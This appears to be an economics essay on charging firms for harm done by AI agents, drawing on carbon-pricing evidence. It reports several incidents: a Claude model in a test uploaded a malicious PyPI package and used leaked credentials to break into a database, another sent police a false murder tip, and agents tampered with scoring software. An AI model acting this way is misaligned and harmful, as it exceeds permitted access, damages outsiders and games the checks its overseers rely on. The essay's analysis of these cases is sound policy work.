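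Public databases depend on someone outside the company learning of an incident. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the OECD's incident monitor both draw mainly on news reports. Neither could have listed the false tip before October.

A regulator could estimate how many incidents such databases miss by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first contains 40% of the incidents in the second, so it may contain about 40% of all incidents, which would make the total about 500. This assumes that incidents enter the two databases independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap more, and the estimated detection rate will be too high. Companies' own logs would make a better second list if a regulator can check what firms report from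 them.

### Developer, deployer or user

A known harm still has to be traced to a firm, and often more than one firm contributed. A developer trains the model, a deployer decides what an agent built on the model can access, and a user tells the agent what to do. Faivre and Cen note that these roles overlap, because companies often train a developer's model further for their own products. They warn that a tax on any form of training could discourage useful adjustments. Similarly, holding every company that adjusts a model liable for whatever the model does could discourage further safety training.

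The four hacking incidents show how hard it can be to divide responsibility. An outside partner built the tests. Each prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

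Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also thinks a well-behaved model would have stopped. If both are right, fixing either fault would have prevented all the harm, and by that measure the partner and Anthropic each caused 100% of it. The evidence can show what each party could have prevented, but not how much each should pay.

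Activity logs can help answer the first part. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the original transcripts, changed some of the information they saw, and watched what they did next. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that clearer instructions could have prevented some of the harm. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. This suggests a problem with the model's training, which was Anthropic's responsibility.

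Anthropic also compared models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons could show how much harm a deployer would have avoided by choosing a different model. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

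The same logs can support different conclusions. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. A record of an agent's actions is better evidence than the agent's own explanation of them. The first interpretation was also more favorable to Anthropic's models, which is a reason not to leave the interpretation of logs to the company that may have to pay for the harm.

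Logs are useful only if somebody knows whose to check. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers, which would show the websites and people they deal with that they are agents and could name the firm responsible. An identifier on the false tip could have shown the Philadelphia police at once that a machine had sent it. Identifiers would probably have helped Hugging Face less, because agents that break out of a test have no reason to identify themselves. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to distinguish those agents from people.

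Once investigators have identified the firm, a log of the agent's instructions and permissions can settle many disputes between deployers and users. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant instructions. They barred Claude from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". If a customer had written them, Anthropic and the customer might have argued over whether a false murder tip counts as destructive. Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user in this test, so it could not shift responsibility to another party.

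For models that anyone can download and run, the developer may have no record of what happened, and the deployer may not have kept one either. A court could presume against a deployer that kept no logs, since otherwise deployers could avoid the charge most easily by destroying the evidence.

### Why a cheating rate is not a harm rate

Tests could allow a regulator to price risk without waiting for incidents. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores their work. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and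 Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate is 78 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it does not necessarily do 78 times as much harm. The rate counts a minor shortcut and a major loss equally. Cheating also often hurts the agent's own user rather than an outsider. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. If both teams work for the same customer, that loss is not external.

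To turn a cheating rate into expected harm per task, a regulator would have to multiply it by the share of real tasks that resemble the test, the share of cheating that hurts outsiders, and the average damage when it does. Suppose a model cheats in 8% of test runs, a quarter of its cheating hurts an outsider, and the average damage is $200. If one real task in five resembles the test, the expected harm is $0.80 a task. If only one in 500 does, the expected harm is less than one cent a task.

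Test conditions can also differ from normal use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs (21%). AISI had asked the model to carry out a hacking exercise, internet access was deliberately switched on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off, so 21% is not a reasonable estimate for ordinary tasks.

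*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety document, reports that Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of runs in one set of tests, while Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. These figures give a sense of how large the gap can be, but they cover different behaviours, and one task can involve many responses, so their ratio cannot be used to convert one rate into the other.

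Even the ranking of companies may depend on the test. In AISI's hacking tasks in July, the three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and the two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). In Gray Swan's tests, an OpenAI model cheated least. The two organisations tested different models on different tasks, so either the models or the tasks could explain the difference in ranking.

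Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem. Regulators could measure how well a test predicts harm by regressing the harm each model causes per million real tasks on its test score. A high R² would justify basing charges or insurance premiums on the score. Companies would then have a reason to train their models for the test, which could weaken the link between scores and harm. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but companies could still train on similar tasks.

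## Putting a money value on the harm

A regulator must express the harm in money to tell whether a charge covers a tenth of it or all of it. Climate economists have tried to do this since at least the early 1990s by estimating the social cost of carbon, the total future damage from one more tonne emitted. Estimates by researchers and governments have since ranged from $1 to more than $1,000 per tonne.

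### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a dollar figure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated its latest social cost of carbon with four linked models, which Prest (2026) explains in *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*. The first projects population, income and emissions up to the year 2300. The second estimates how those emissions would change temperatures and sea levels. The third puts a money value on the resulting harms, such as deaths from heat, smaller harvests and flooded property, and subtracts gains such as lower heating bills. The fourth converts future damage into its value today.

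To find the effect of one more tonne of carbon dioxide, researchers run the models with and without an extra pulse of emissions and divide the difference in damage by the number of tonnes in the pulse. Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow or how strongly the climate will respond, so they repeat the calculation 10,000 times with different assumptions and average the results.

Discounting converts future damage to its value today. At a discount rate *r*, damage *D* that occurs in *t* years counts as *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as $226 at a rate of 1.5%, $138 at 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. Carbon dioxide does damage for centuries, so small changes in the rate have large effects on the estimated harm.

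Economists often calculate the discount rate with Frank Ramsey's formula, *r* = *ρ* + *ηg*. Here *ρ* is the discount on future people's welfare simply because it comes later, *g* is the growth rate of income per person, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 0.2%, *η* is 1.2 and incomes grow by 1.5% a year, the rate is 2%. EPA chose its values for *ρ* and *η* to match interest rates on government bonds. Some philosophers and economists object that any *ρ* above zero discriminates against people for being born later. In a survey of economists cited in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), the most common answer for *ρ* was zero, but the average was 1.1%.

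### How far the figure has moved

In 2008 a federal appeals court ordered the US Department of Transportation to reconsider a fuel-economy rule because the department had put no value on lower emissions. The department had argued that estimates of that value varied too widely. The judges replied that it was "certainly not zero", and federal agencies began to estimate it. The figures below come from the EPA, Prest, and *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

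| Administration | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 method | About 51 | 3% | Everyone's |
| Trump, 2019 power-plant rule | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% | Americans' |
| Biden, 2021 | 51 | 3% | Everyone's |
| Biden, EPA's 2023 report | 190 (120 to 340) | 2% (2.5% to 1.5%) | Everyone's |
| Trump, from 2025 | No figure | – | – |

The first Trump administration cut the figure from roughly $50 to $8 by counting only damage within the United States, and to $1 by also raising the discount rate from 3% to 7%.

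The increase in 2023 also had two main causes, new research on climate and damage and a lower discount rate. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the old method gave $89 at a discount rate of 2.5%, while EPA's new method, which used the new research, gave $140 at the same rate. Lowering the rate to 2% raised the figure to $230. The lower rate therefore contributed more to the increase than all the new research did.

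Such differences can change decisions. In an example from Prest, an agency chooses between a $400 heating system that emits two tonnes, a $500 system that emits one tonne and an $800 system that emits nothing. At $190 a tonne, the $500 system has the lowest total cost. At $51 the agency should buy the $400 system, and at $1,200 the $800 system.

In *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2* (2022), Kevin Rennert and colleagues had reached an average of $185, nearly the same as EPA's figure, with 90% of their results between $44 and $413. The two figures are not independent, because EPA used their model as one of its three damage models.

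*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. It finds that a permanent 1°C rise in global temperature lowers world output by more than 20%, compared with 1% to 3% in earlier work. Most earlier studies compared warm and cool years within each country, which misses any effect that hits all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead measured how world output changed after unusually warm years for the planet as a whole. Global temperature predicts droughts, storms and heavy rain better than local temperature does, and these extremes account for about half of the estimated loss.

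Bilal and Känzig estimate the social cost of carbon at over $1,200 a tonne, with a 95% confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. When they used local temperatures in the same model, they got only $149. Their main estimate has also changed with each revision. It was $1,056 when Lazarus (2024) discussed the paper at a conference in June 2024, and $1,367 by that November.

A weakness of this approach is the small number of global temperature observations. The main dataset covers 173 countries but has only 60 of these observations, one for each year from 1960 to 2019. A few warm years that happened to coincide with economic trouble could distort the result, although Bilal and Känzig got similar results when they controlled for recessions and when they used data going back to 1860. They also had to assume that the effect of a warm spell lasting a few years carries over to permanent warming, to which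 people have more time to adapt. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, places the estimate at the upper end of the published range.

The uncertainty makes it hard to say how good an existing carbon price is. Suppose firms pay $75 a tonne, about the price in the EU. The squared rule implies that this price secures 78% of the gain from full pricing if a tonne does $51 of harm, 63% if it does $190 and only 12% if it does $1,200. If a tonne does just $8 of harm, a price of $75 is far worse than no price.

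### Which disagreements more data could settle

| Source of disagreement | Effect on the figure | Could more data narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | $120 at 2.5%, $340 at 1.5% | Partly, because the weight on future people is an ethical choice |
| Damage model | $149 from local temperature, over $1,200 from global | Yes, but slowly |
| Whose harm counts | About $8 for Americans, about $50 for everyone | No, though data can show where the damage falls |
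| Rare disasters | No agreed upper limit | Very little, because they are rare |

EPA's three damage models gave $190, $190 and $200 per ton of carbon dioxide at a 2% discount rate. All three leave out most damage from extreme weather and climate tipping points, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Leaving a harm out counts it as zero, so EPA thought its figure was probably too low.

Some of these disagreements would matter more than others for AI agents. A break-in or a fraud usually does its damage within days or months, so the discount rate hardly matters. Whose harm counts could matter a lot, since an American developer's agents can hurt people anywhere. The disagreement over rare disasters may matter most, because there is little experience to go on.

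### The American decision to use no figure

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group behind the government's earlier estimates, and EPA withdrew its 2023 report in March. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the White House official in charge of reviewing regulations, told agencies that they would rarely if ever need to put a money value on emissions. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, wrote that the uncertainties were "too great" and listed among them discount rates, future economic growth and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. According to the journalist Lisa Friedman, the economist Michael Greenstone responded that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

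The appeals court had rejected the same argument from uncertainty in 2008. Clark is right that a single dollar figure can look more exact than it is, but publishing a range would fix that without treating the damage as zero.

EPA's largest decision since then shows how leaving out the damage can change the result. In February 2026 it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, along with the emission limits for cars and trucks that rested on it. EPA expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), but put no value on the damage from them. In the least favourable of EPA's four scenarios, the repeal cost $180 billion more than it saved, and in the most favourable it saved $920 billion more than it cost. At $190 a tonne, the extra emissions would do roughly $1.6 trillion of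 damage before discounting, which exceeds the net benefit in even the most favourable scenario. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that the costs of the repeal could exceed its benefits by about $1.5 trillion.

In September, EPA also revoked the limits on power plants, as Gross (2026) reported in *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial With Plan to Repeal Power Plant Rules*. Other governments still use the withdrawn figures. Prest counts at least 15 U.S. states that have used a social cost of carbon, and Canada and Germany have adopted versions of EPA's 2023 method.

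### When the worst cases dominate the average

Expected damage is calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A $1 billion loss with a 1% chance contributes $10 million. If a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, the next contributions are $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total stays below $11.2 million. If a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely, every contribution is $10 million and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call distributions like the second one fat-tailed.

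Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate damage may have a fat tail, because scientists have limited data on how far the planet could warm and cannot rule out very high values. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. If *η* is 2, halving someone's income makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. If each further halving of future income is at least a quarter as likely as the one before, the expected value of an extra future dollar has no limit, even though humanity cannot lose more than everything it has. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything today to protect the future. Weitzman didn't recommend that, but concluded that the answer depends on how bad the worst case can be, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis hides this.

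William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models of the social cost of carbon, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, yet they accept small risks of death whenever they drive. Societies can also learn how bad warming is and change course before the worst happens.

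Nordhaus's reply makes the total finite, but someone still has to choose the maximum loss. In the fat-tailed example, a ceiling of $1 trillion allows four contributions of $10 million each, so expected damage is $40 million. A ceiling of $100 trillion allows six, or $60 million. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold raises expected damage by half. With a fatter tail, expected damage would depend much more on the ceiling.

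### Building a figure for AI agents

A regulator could add up the harm from a million agent tasks in the same way. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Harm from a million tasks | Number or chance | Cost of each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Serious incidents | 5 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Disaster | 1 in 10,000 | $4 billion | $400,000 |
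| Total | | | $800,000 |

The total is $0.80 a task, the harm assumed in the running example. Half of it comes from a $4 billion disaster that will probably never happen. A loss of that size is not especially extreme. It equals 400 deaths at $10 million a life, which is close to the value American agencies use.

A regulator who leaves out the disaster estimates the expected harm at $0.40 a task. If the disaster's chance is really 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $4.40 a task. No task in the running example is worth more than $2 to the firm, so it would be best to run none, as it would be for any chance above 1 in 2,500. A firm that paid only $0.80 a task would still run 1.2 million tasks a month, at an expected net cost to society of $3.6 million.

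The firm's agents cause about 200 minor incidents a month, so a regulator could soon estimate their rate. But to be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 per million tasks, the regulator would need to see about 3 billion tasks without one. That would take the firm 125 years. The whole industry could reach that number much sooner, but its models would change in the meantime, and a safe record for old models is only weak evidence that new ones are safe.

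The regulator must therefore rely partly on judgement, and even a small doubt can greatly increase the estimated harm. Suppose experts give a 90% probability that the chance of a $4 billion disaster is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% probability that it is 1 in 1,000. The average chance is then 1.9 in 10,000, which raises the expected harm from $0.80 to $1.16 a task. If a $40 billion disaster is also possible and a tenth as likely as the $4 billion one, it adds another $0.76 a task.

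IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), which put the average cost of a breach at $4.4 million, could help with part of this calculation. This figure mostly measures the cost to the organisation whose data leaked, which is an external harm when somebody else's agent breaks in. But it leaves out much of the harm to the people the data describes, and breaches large enough to study are probably worse than the typical incident.

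The economist Charles Jones considered the worst case in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If people value their lives at $10 million, they would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of dying, which is more than the average American produces in a year. In most versions of Jones's model, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income each year to reduce the risk, even with no weight on future generations. The result depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how far spending would lower that chance, and experts disagree widely about both. Jones's figure is also a budget for a whole society, so turning it into a harm price would require estimating how much one more task or model adds to the risk.

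### Harms without a market price

Agents can also invade people's privacy, discriminate against them or make them less willing to trust one another. Economists estimate the value of avoiding such harms by studying people's choices or surveying them. For example, the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggests how much they value a lower risk of death.

Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested the first method on privacy in *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013). They gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and others a $12 card that would link purchases to their names, then let them swap. About half of those with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those with the $12 card swapped. People seem to demand more for giving up privacy than they will pay to get it. An agent that leaks data takes away privacy people already had, so the larger amount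 is probably the right one to charge.

Surveys can put a value on harms that don't affect what anyone buys. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, researchers working for the state of Alaska asked Americans how much they would pay to prevent another one, and estimated a total of $2.8 billion. Critics doubt that such answers measure value, because the amounts may barely change with the size of the harm. In another survey, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

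Discrimination is harder to value. If a hiring agent wrongly rejects someone, a court can estimate the lost wages, but that estimate doesn't include the humiliation. Asking victims how much they would pay to avoid the humiliation would give lower figures for poor people because they have less money.

Often, no single victim can claim compensation for lost trust. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police cost them little by itself, but many such tips would force the police to check whether every tip came from a person. If a force received 10,000 tips a year and spent an extra $5 checking each, the cost would be $50,000 a year. That is a minimum because it leaves out the harm from real tips that officers might come to ignore.

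Some philosophers think that certain harms should have no price. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value some things, such as equal standing, in ways that money cannot express. Even an accurate charge for racial discrimination would let a firm discriminate as long as it paid, which the law forbids. The parents in the day-care experiment may have similarly concluded that they could be late as long as they paid.

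The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that a price works better than a prohibition when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. If they know what conduct is right but can't measure the harm, a prohibition works better, provided the penalty is high enough to deter. By that rule, governments should forbid deliberate discrimination and charge for the minor damage that agents do to computer systems.

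Many cases fall in between, because agents can discriminate without anyone intending it. No developer can guarantee that a hiring agent will never discriminate, and a ban does not specify how much testing is enough. Someone has to weigh the cost of more testing against the discrimination it would prevent, even if nobody states a money value for that harm.

### Prices set to meet a target

Some governments set a carbon price without valuing the damage. British officials estimate the cost of the most expensive cut needed to reach the country's legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, and use that cost to judge policies. The values they published in 2021 rise from £241 for a tonne emitted in 2020 to £378 in 2050. A French government commission used a similar method in 2019 and recommended €250 a tonne for 2030.

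Setting a price to meet an emissions target requires forecasts of what it will cost to cut emissions over a few decades, which are easier to check and correct than forecasts of damage up to 2300. But the government still has to choose the target, which is the hard question. EPA warns that the cost of meeting a target is not an alternative measure of damage, and a very strict target could cost more than the harm it prevents. A government that uses only a target also cannot tell what share of the harm its price covers.

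A government might aim to cut minor incidents involving AI agents from 100 per million tasks to 40. If the most expensive safeguard needed costs $1,500 for each incident it prevents, a charge of $1,500 per incident would be enough to reach that target, and the government wouldn't have to work out whether an incident does $2,000 of harm.

A target for disasters would have to be a probability, because a government can't wait for disasters to happen and then count them. Aviation regulators already require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can show they meet this standard by testing parts and combining their failure rates, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the chance that an agent will cause a disaster.

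## Whom to charge, and how far the cost is passed on

Once a regulator has a figure for the harm, it must decide whom to charge. A charge gives whoever controls the safeguards a reason to use them, even if the company that pays it raises its prices by the full amount. Pass-through, the part of the charge added to the next buyer's price, determines whether buyers also cut back or switch to safer products.

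Suppose competing firms sell the running example's 2 million tasks a month. Each task does $0.80 of harm, and the $0.10 safeguard described earlier would halve that. A firm that pays for all the harm it does can spend $0.10 a task on the safeguard to save $0.40. It saves the same amount whether the market price of a task has risen by $0.80 or not at all, because one firm among many doesn't affect that price. If every firm installs the safeguard and buyers still order 2 million tasks, society gains $600,000 a month. If the price also rises by $0.50, to cover the safeguard and the remaining harm, buyers order only 1.5 million tasks and society gains another $125,000 a month. If no safeguard were worth buying, the whole gain would have to come from buyers ordering fewer tasks, so pass-through would matter much more.

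### How much of a charge reaches the buyer

In a competitive market, pass-through is *S*/(*S* + *D*). *S* is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers offer more when the price rises by 1%. *D* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers order less for the same rise, written as a positive number.

If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, pass-through is 75%. For a task that sells for $1.00, a charge of 8 cents raises the buyer's price by 6 cents and leaves the seller with 2 cents less. Buyers order 6% fewer tasks and sellers offer 6% fewer, so the market balances. If a shortage of chips kept *S* down to 0.5, pass-through would be only a third, and the same charge would reduce orders by 2.7%.

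If the law bills the buyer instead, sellers have to cut their price to 98 cents, and with the charge a task again costs the buyer $1.06. The number of tasks in this economic model is therefore the same whoever pays, as economists often conclude about taxes. Safeguards do depend on who pays, because a user who pays the charge can't retrain the AI model.

A firm with market power may pass on less. The monopolist in the running example faces a straight-line demand curve, so a charge of $0.80 raises its price by only $0.40. Raising the price by the full $0.80 would lose it too many sales. But if demand always falls by 3% for each 1% rise in price, a monopolist's most profitable price is 1.5 times its cost, so the same charge adds $1.20 to the price. Pass-through can exceed 100% when each further $1 rise in price drives away a smaller proportion of the remaining buyers.

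*Carbon cost pass-through in industrial sectors* (Neuhoff and Ritz, 2019) derives a formula for pass-through in a market with a few identical firms, some of which may escape the charge. With straight-line demand, pass-through is *N*ᵢ/(*N*ᵢ + *N*ₒ + 1 + *h*), where *N*ᵢ firms pay, *N*ₒ firms don't, and *h* measures how steeply a firm's costs rise as it produces more. If five AI developers all pay and *h* is zero, pass-through is 83%. If two of the five are abroad and escape the charge, it falls to 50%, because the three that pay lose customers to the other two when they raise prices.

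### Electricity in Spain and Italy

The best evidence on pass-through comes from the early years of the EU ETS. Fabra and Reguant (2013), in *Pass-through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, used the hourly bids of Spanish power plants from January 2004 to February 2006. They used only the changes in emissions costs that came from the European allowance price, which Spanish companies hardly affect. Simply comparing electricity prices with emissions costs would make higher emissions costs seem to lower electricity prices, because coal plants, which emit most, tend to set the price at night, when demand and prices are low.

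They found that each extra euro of emissions costs raised the wholesale price by 77 to 86 cents on average, and by about a euro in peak hours. The increase was smaller at other times, probably because companies bid below cost at night to avoid shutting plants down and restarting them. The electricity market favoured high pass-through because all the companies faced the same allowance price, buyers barely responded to price, and the companies changed at least one bid on about 80% of days. Even so, retail prices did not reflect the added cost in the short run, because the government regulated them.

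Italian estimates look much lower, but they don't measure the share of a cost increase that is passed on. *Carbon cost pass-through rate in power system* (Duttilo and Lisi, 2026) puts pass-through at 32% for 2016 to 2020 and 29% for 2021 to 2024, and concludes that generators absorbed part of the cost. Its model relates percentage changes in carbon costs to percentage changes in electricity prices relative to fuel costs. Suppose electricity costs €100 a megawatt-hour and €20 of that is carbon. If carbon costs rise by 10%, or €2, and the price rises by 3%, or €3, generators have passed on 150% of the increase, but the model's estimate would be 30%.

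Fabra and Reguant estimate a peak-hour pass-through of 1.05 when they measure costs and prices in euros, but 0.15 when they use logarithms, which capture percentage changes. Duttilo and Lisi's carbon cost also varies with each day's mix of power plants, and they say their design is not causal. Their figures show that Italian electricity prices rise with carbon costs, but not that generators bore 70% of those costs.

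Their account of earlier Italian research is also unreliable. In one passage they write that pass-through rose from near zero in 2005–2007 to 82% in 2013–2015, but their table shows it falling. The original study, Mazzarella (2017) in *Electricity Markets and Environmental Policies*, found that it fell from about 70% in 2005–2007 to 30% in 2008–2012 and roughly zero in 2013–2015. Mazzarella used plants' bids and a method like Fabra and Reguant's, and links the last drop to financial traders who owned no power plants but increasingly set the price after a 2012 reform.

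Baranek, Boffa and Kastl (2021), in *Revisiting Cap-and-Trade in Presence of Publicly Owned Polluters*, offer another explanation for low pass-through in Italy. They found that private companies included nearly all of their carbon costs in their bids, while Enel, the largest generator, which is state-controlled, did not fully include its own. This held even when they compared Enel's plants with very similar ones owned by others. They suggest that a state-controlled company may care about pleasing voters as well as making a profit.

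This also weakens the incentive to install safeguards, because a charge only works on a firm that wants to avoid paying it. An AI company that cares more about releasing the next model before its rivals do than about this year's profit might respond as weakly as Enel did.

### Refineries, steel and cement

For other industries, the European Commission paid two research organisations, CE Delft and the Öko-Institut, to study more than 50 series of product prices. In *Ex-post investigation of cost pass-through in the EU ETS*, de Bruyn, Vergeer and colleagues (2015) estimated how much each price reflected the costs of carbon, materials, energy, labour and capital. They found significant pass-through of carbon costs for about 60% of the prices. Among these, they estimated pass-through of 80% to 100% for petrol, 100% or more for diesel, 55% to 85% for most steel and 20% to 40% for most cement.

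*An independent peer review of the study "Ex-post investigation of cost pass-through"* (2016), by the French research institute I4CE, criticizes these results for refineries and petrochemicals but does not cover steel. De Bruyn and colleagues counted a result as significant if there was less than a 10% chance of getting it without any pass-through. At the more usual 5%, only 8 of the 18 refinery results were significant. They also used average costs, although competitive prices depend on the cost of producing the last unit. If a coal plant sets the electricity price and emits twice as much as the average plant, their method would give a pass-through of 200% when the true rate is 100%.

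Two industry groups, CEFIC and FuelsEurope, commissioned the review, and their members stood to lose free allowances if the Commission believed the results under review. But the objections are sound, and de Bruyn and colleagues themselves call their rates indicative. Reporting rates only for the significant cases also tends to overstate pass-through. Neuhoff and Ritz reviewed the wider literature and concluded that pass-through in industry is probably below 50% in most cases, partly because importers don't pay the EU's carbon price.

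American cement makers passed on more than 100% of increases in their fuel costs. Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017), in *Pass-through in a concentrated industry*, compared regional cement prices with plants' fuel costs from 1980 to 2010. Pass-through was higher where plants had fewer competitors nearby, as theory predicts when it exceeds 100%. They estimate that producers would bear only about 11% of the burden of a carbon price. Producers would still lose some profitable sales.

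The gap between American and European cement may arise partly because higher fuel prices also raise the costs of many foreign producers, while a carbon price at home doesn't. The European estimates are also less precise, which may explain some of the gap.

Economists have no charge on agents' harm to study, but they could look at how AI prices respond to other costs, such as chip rental. They would need to measure the response in dollars to avoid the problem with the Italian figures, and they would need to separate it from price changes with other causes, such as more efficient models. AI prices will probably follow costs less closely than Spanish electricity prices did, because AI companies don't submit new bids every day and some may be selling below cost.

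### Why customers paid for free allowances

In the first years of the EU ETS, governments gave companies almost all of their allowances for free, but customers still paid for them. Suppose a power company holds free allowances that sell for €20 each. Its coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so producing one more megawatt-hour uses up an allowance that the company could have sold. The company will produce it only if the electricity price covers both the fuel and the lost €20.

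Fabra and Reguant tested whether companies think this way by looking at bids separately from market prices. Across the Spanish industry, bids rose almost one for one with the cost of allowances, so the companies charged customers for a cost they had never paid. Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets* puts the windfall at 80% of their emissions costs. Owners of nuclear and hydroelectric plants also gained, because they emitted nothing and sold at the same higher price. Spain later taxed the windfall, which led to a long court case.

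Oeko-Institut's *Industry pass-through of ETS-related costs* objects that such profits violate the principle that polluters should pay. They do, but companies still had an incentive to cut emissions, because each tonne they avoided left them one more allowance to sell, however many they had received for free. The incentive depends on the charge for one more unit, so the total bill mostly determines who ends up richer.

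A government could therefore compensate AI companies without giving up the incentive. In the running example, a firm that pays the full harm price runs 1.2 million tasks a month and owes $960,000. A fixed monthly credit of that amount would cancel the bill, but each additional task would still cost the firm $0.80. If the firm ran only 1 million tasks, the government would have to pay the firm the unused $160,000 in cash.

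An exemption can remove the incentive to prevent harm. If the government waived the charge on each company's first 100 incidents a month, a company with 80 incidents would save nothing by preventing one. A company with 300 would still save the full charge, unless it could split into three companies that each stayed within the exemption. Credits based on recent harm can also weaken the incentive. If each dollar of harm this year added 60 cents to next year's credit, the priced share would be only about 0.4.

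Some industries receive free allowances in proportion to their output. Suppose a steel maker emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and receives 1.5 allowances for it, at €50 each. Making another tonne of steel then adds only €25 to its carbon costs, so Neuhoff and Ritz expect a smaller rise in the steel price. But the steel maker still saves €50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it cuts without making less steel. A rebate to AI companies based on how much work their agents do would likewise give customers less reason to cut back on using them.

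Italy tried to go further in February 2026 with a plan to refund gas plants' carbon costs, up to the amount an efficient plant would incur (HSF Kramer, *The new energy bills decree*, 2026). An efficient plant would then pay nothing for the emissions from one more megawatt-hour. This would lower electricity prices but also weaken the price signal to buyers, whereas a fixed payment would do neither. In April the European Commission set conditions for state aid that the refund does not meet, according to Ashurst's *EU Rejects Italy's ETS-Based Power Price Reduction under the "Decreto Bollette"* (2026).

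### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. With AI agents, who that is depends on the kind of harm.

| Who pays | What they can do cheaply | What they can't easily do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train and test a model once for everyone who uses it | Control what each deployer lets an agent reach |
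| Deployer | Limit permissions, monitor agents, choose between models | Retrain the model |
| User | Give clear instructions, skip tasks that aren't worth the risk | Judge how safe a model is, or pay for a large loss |

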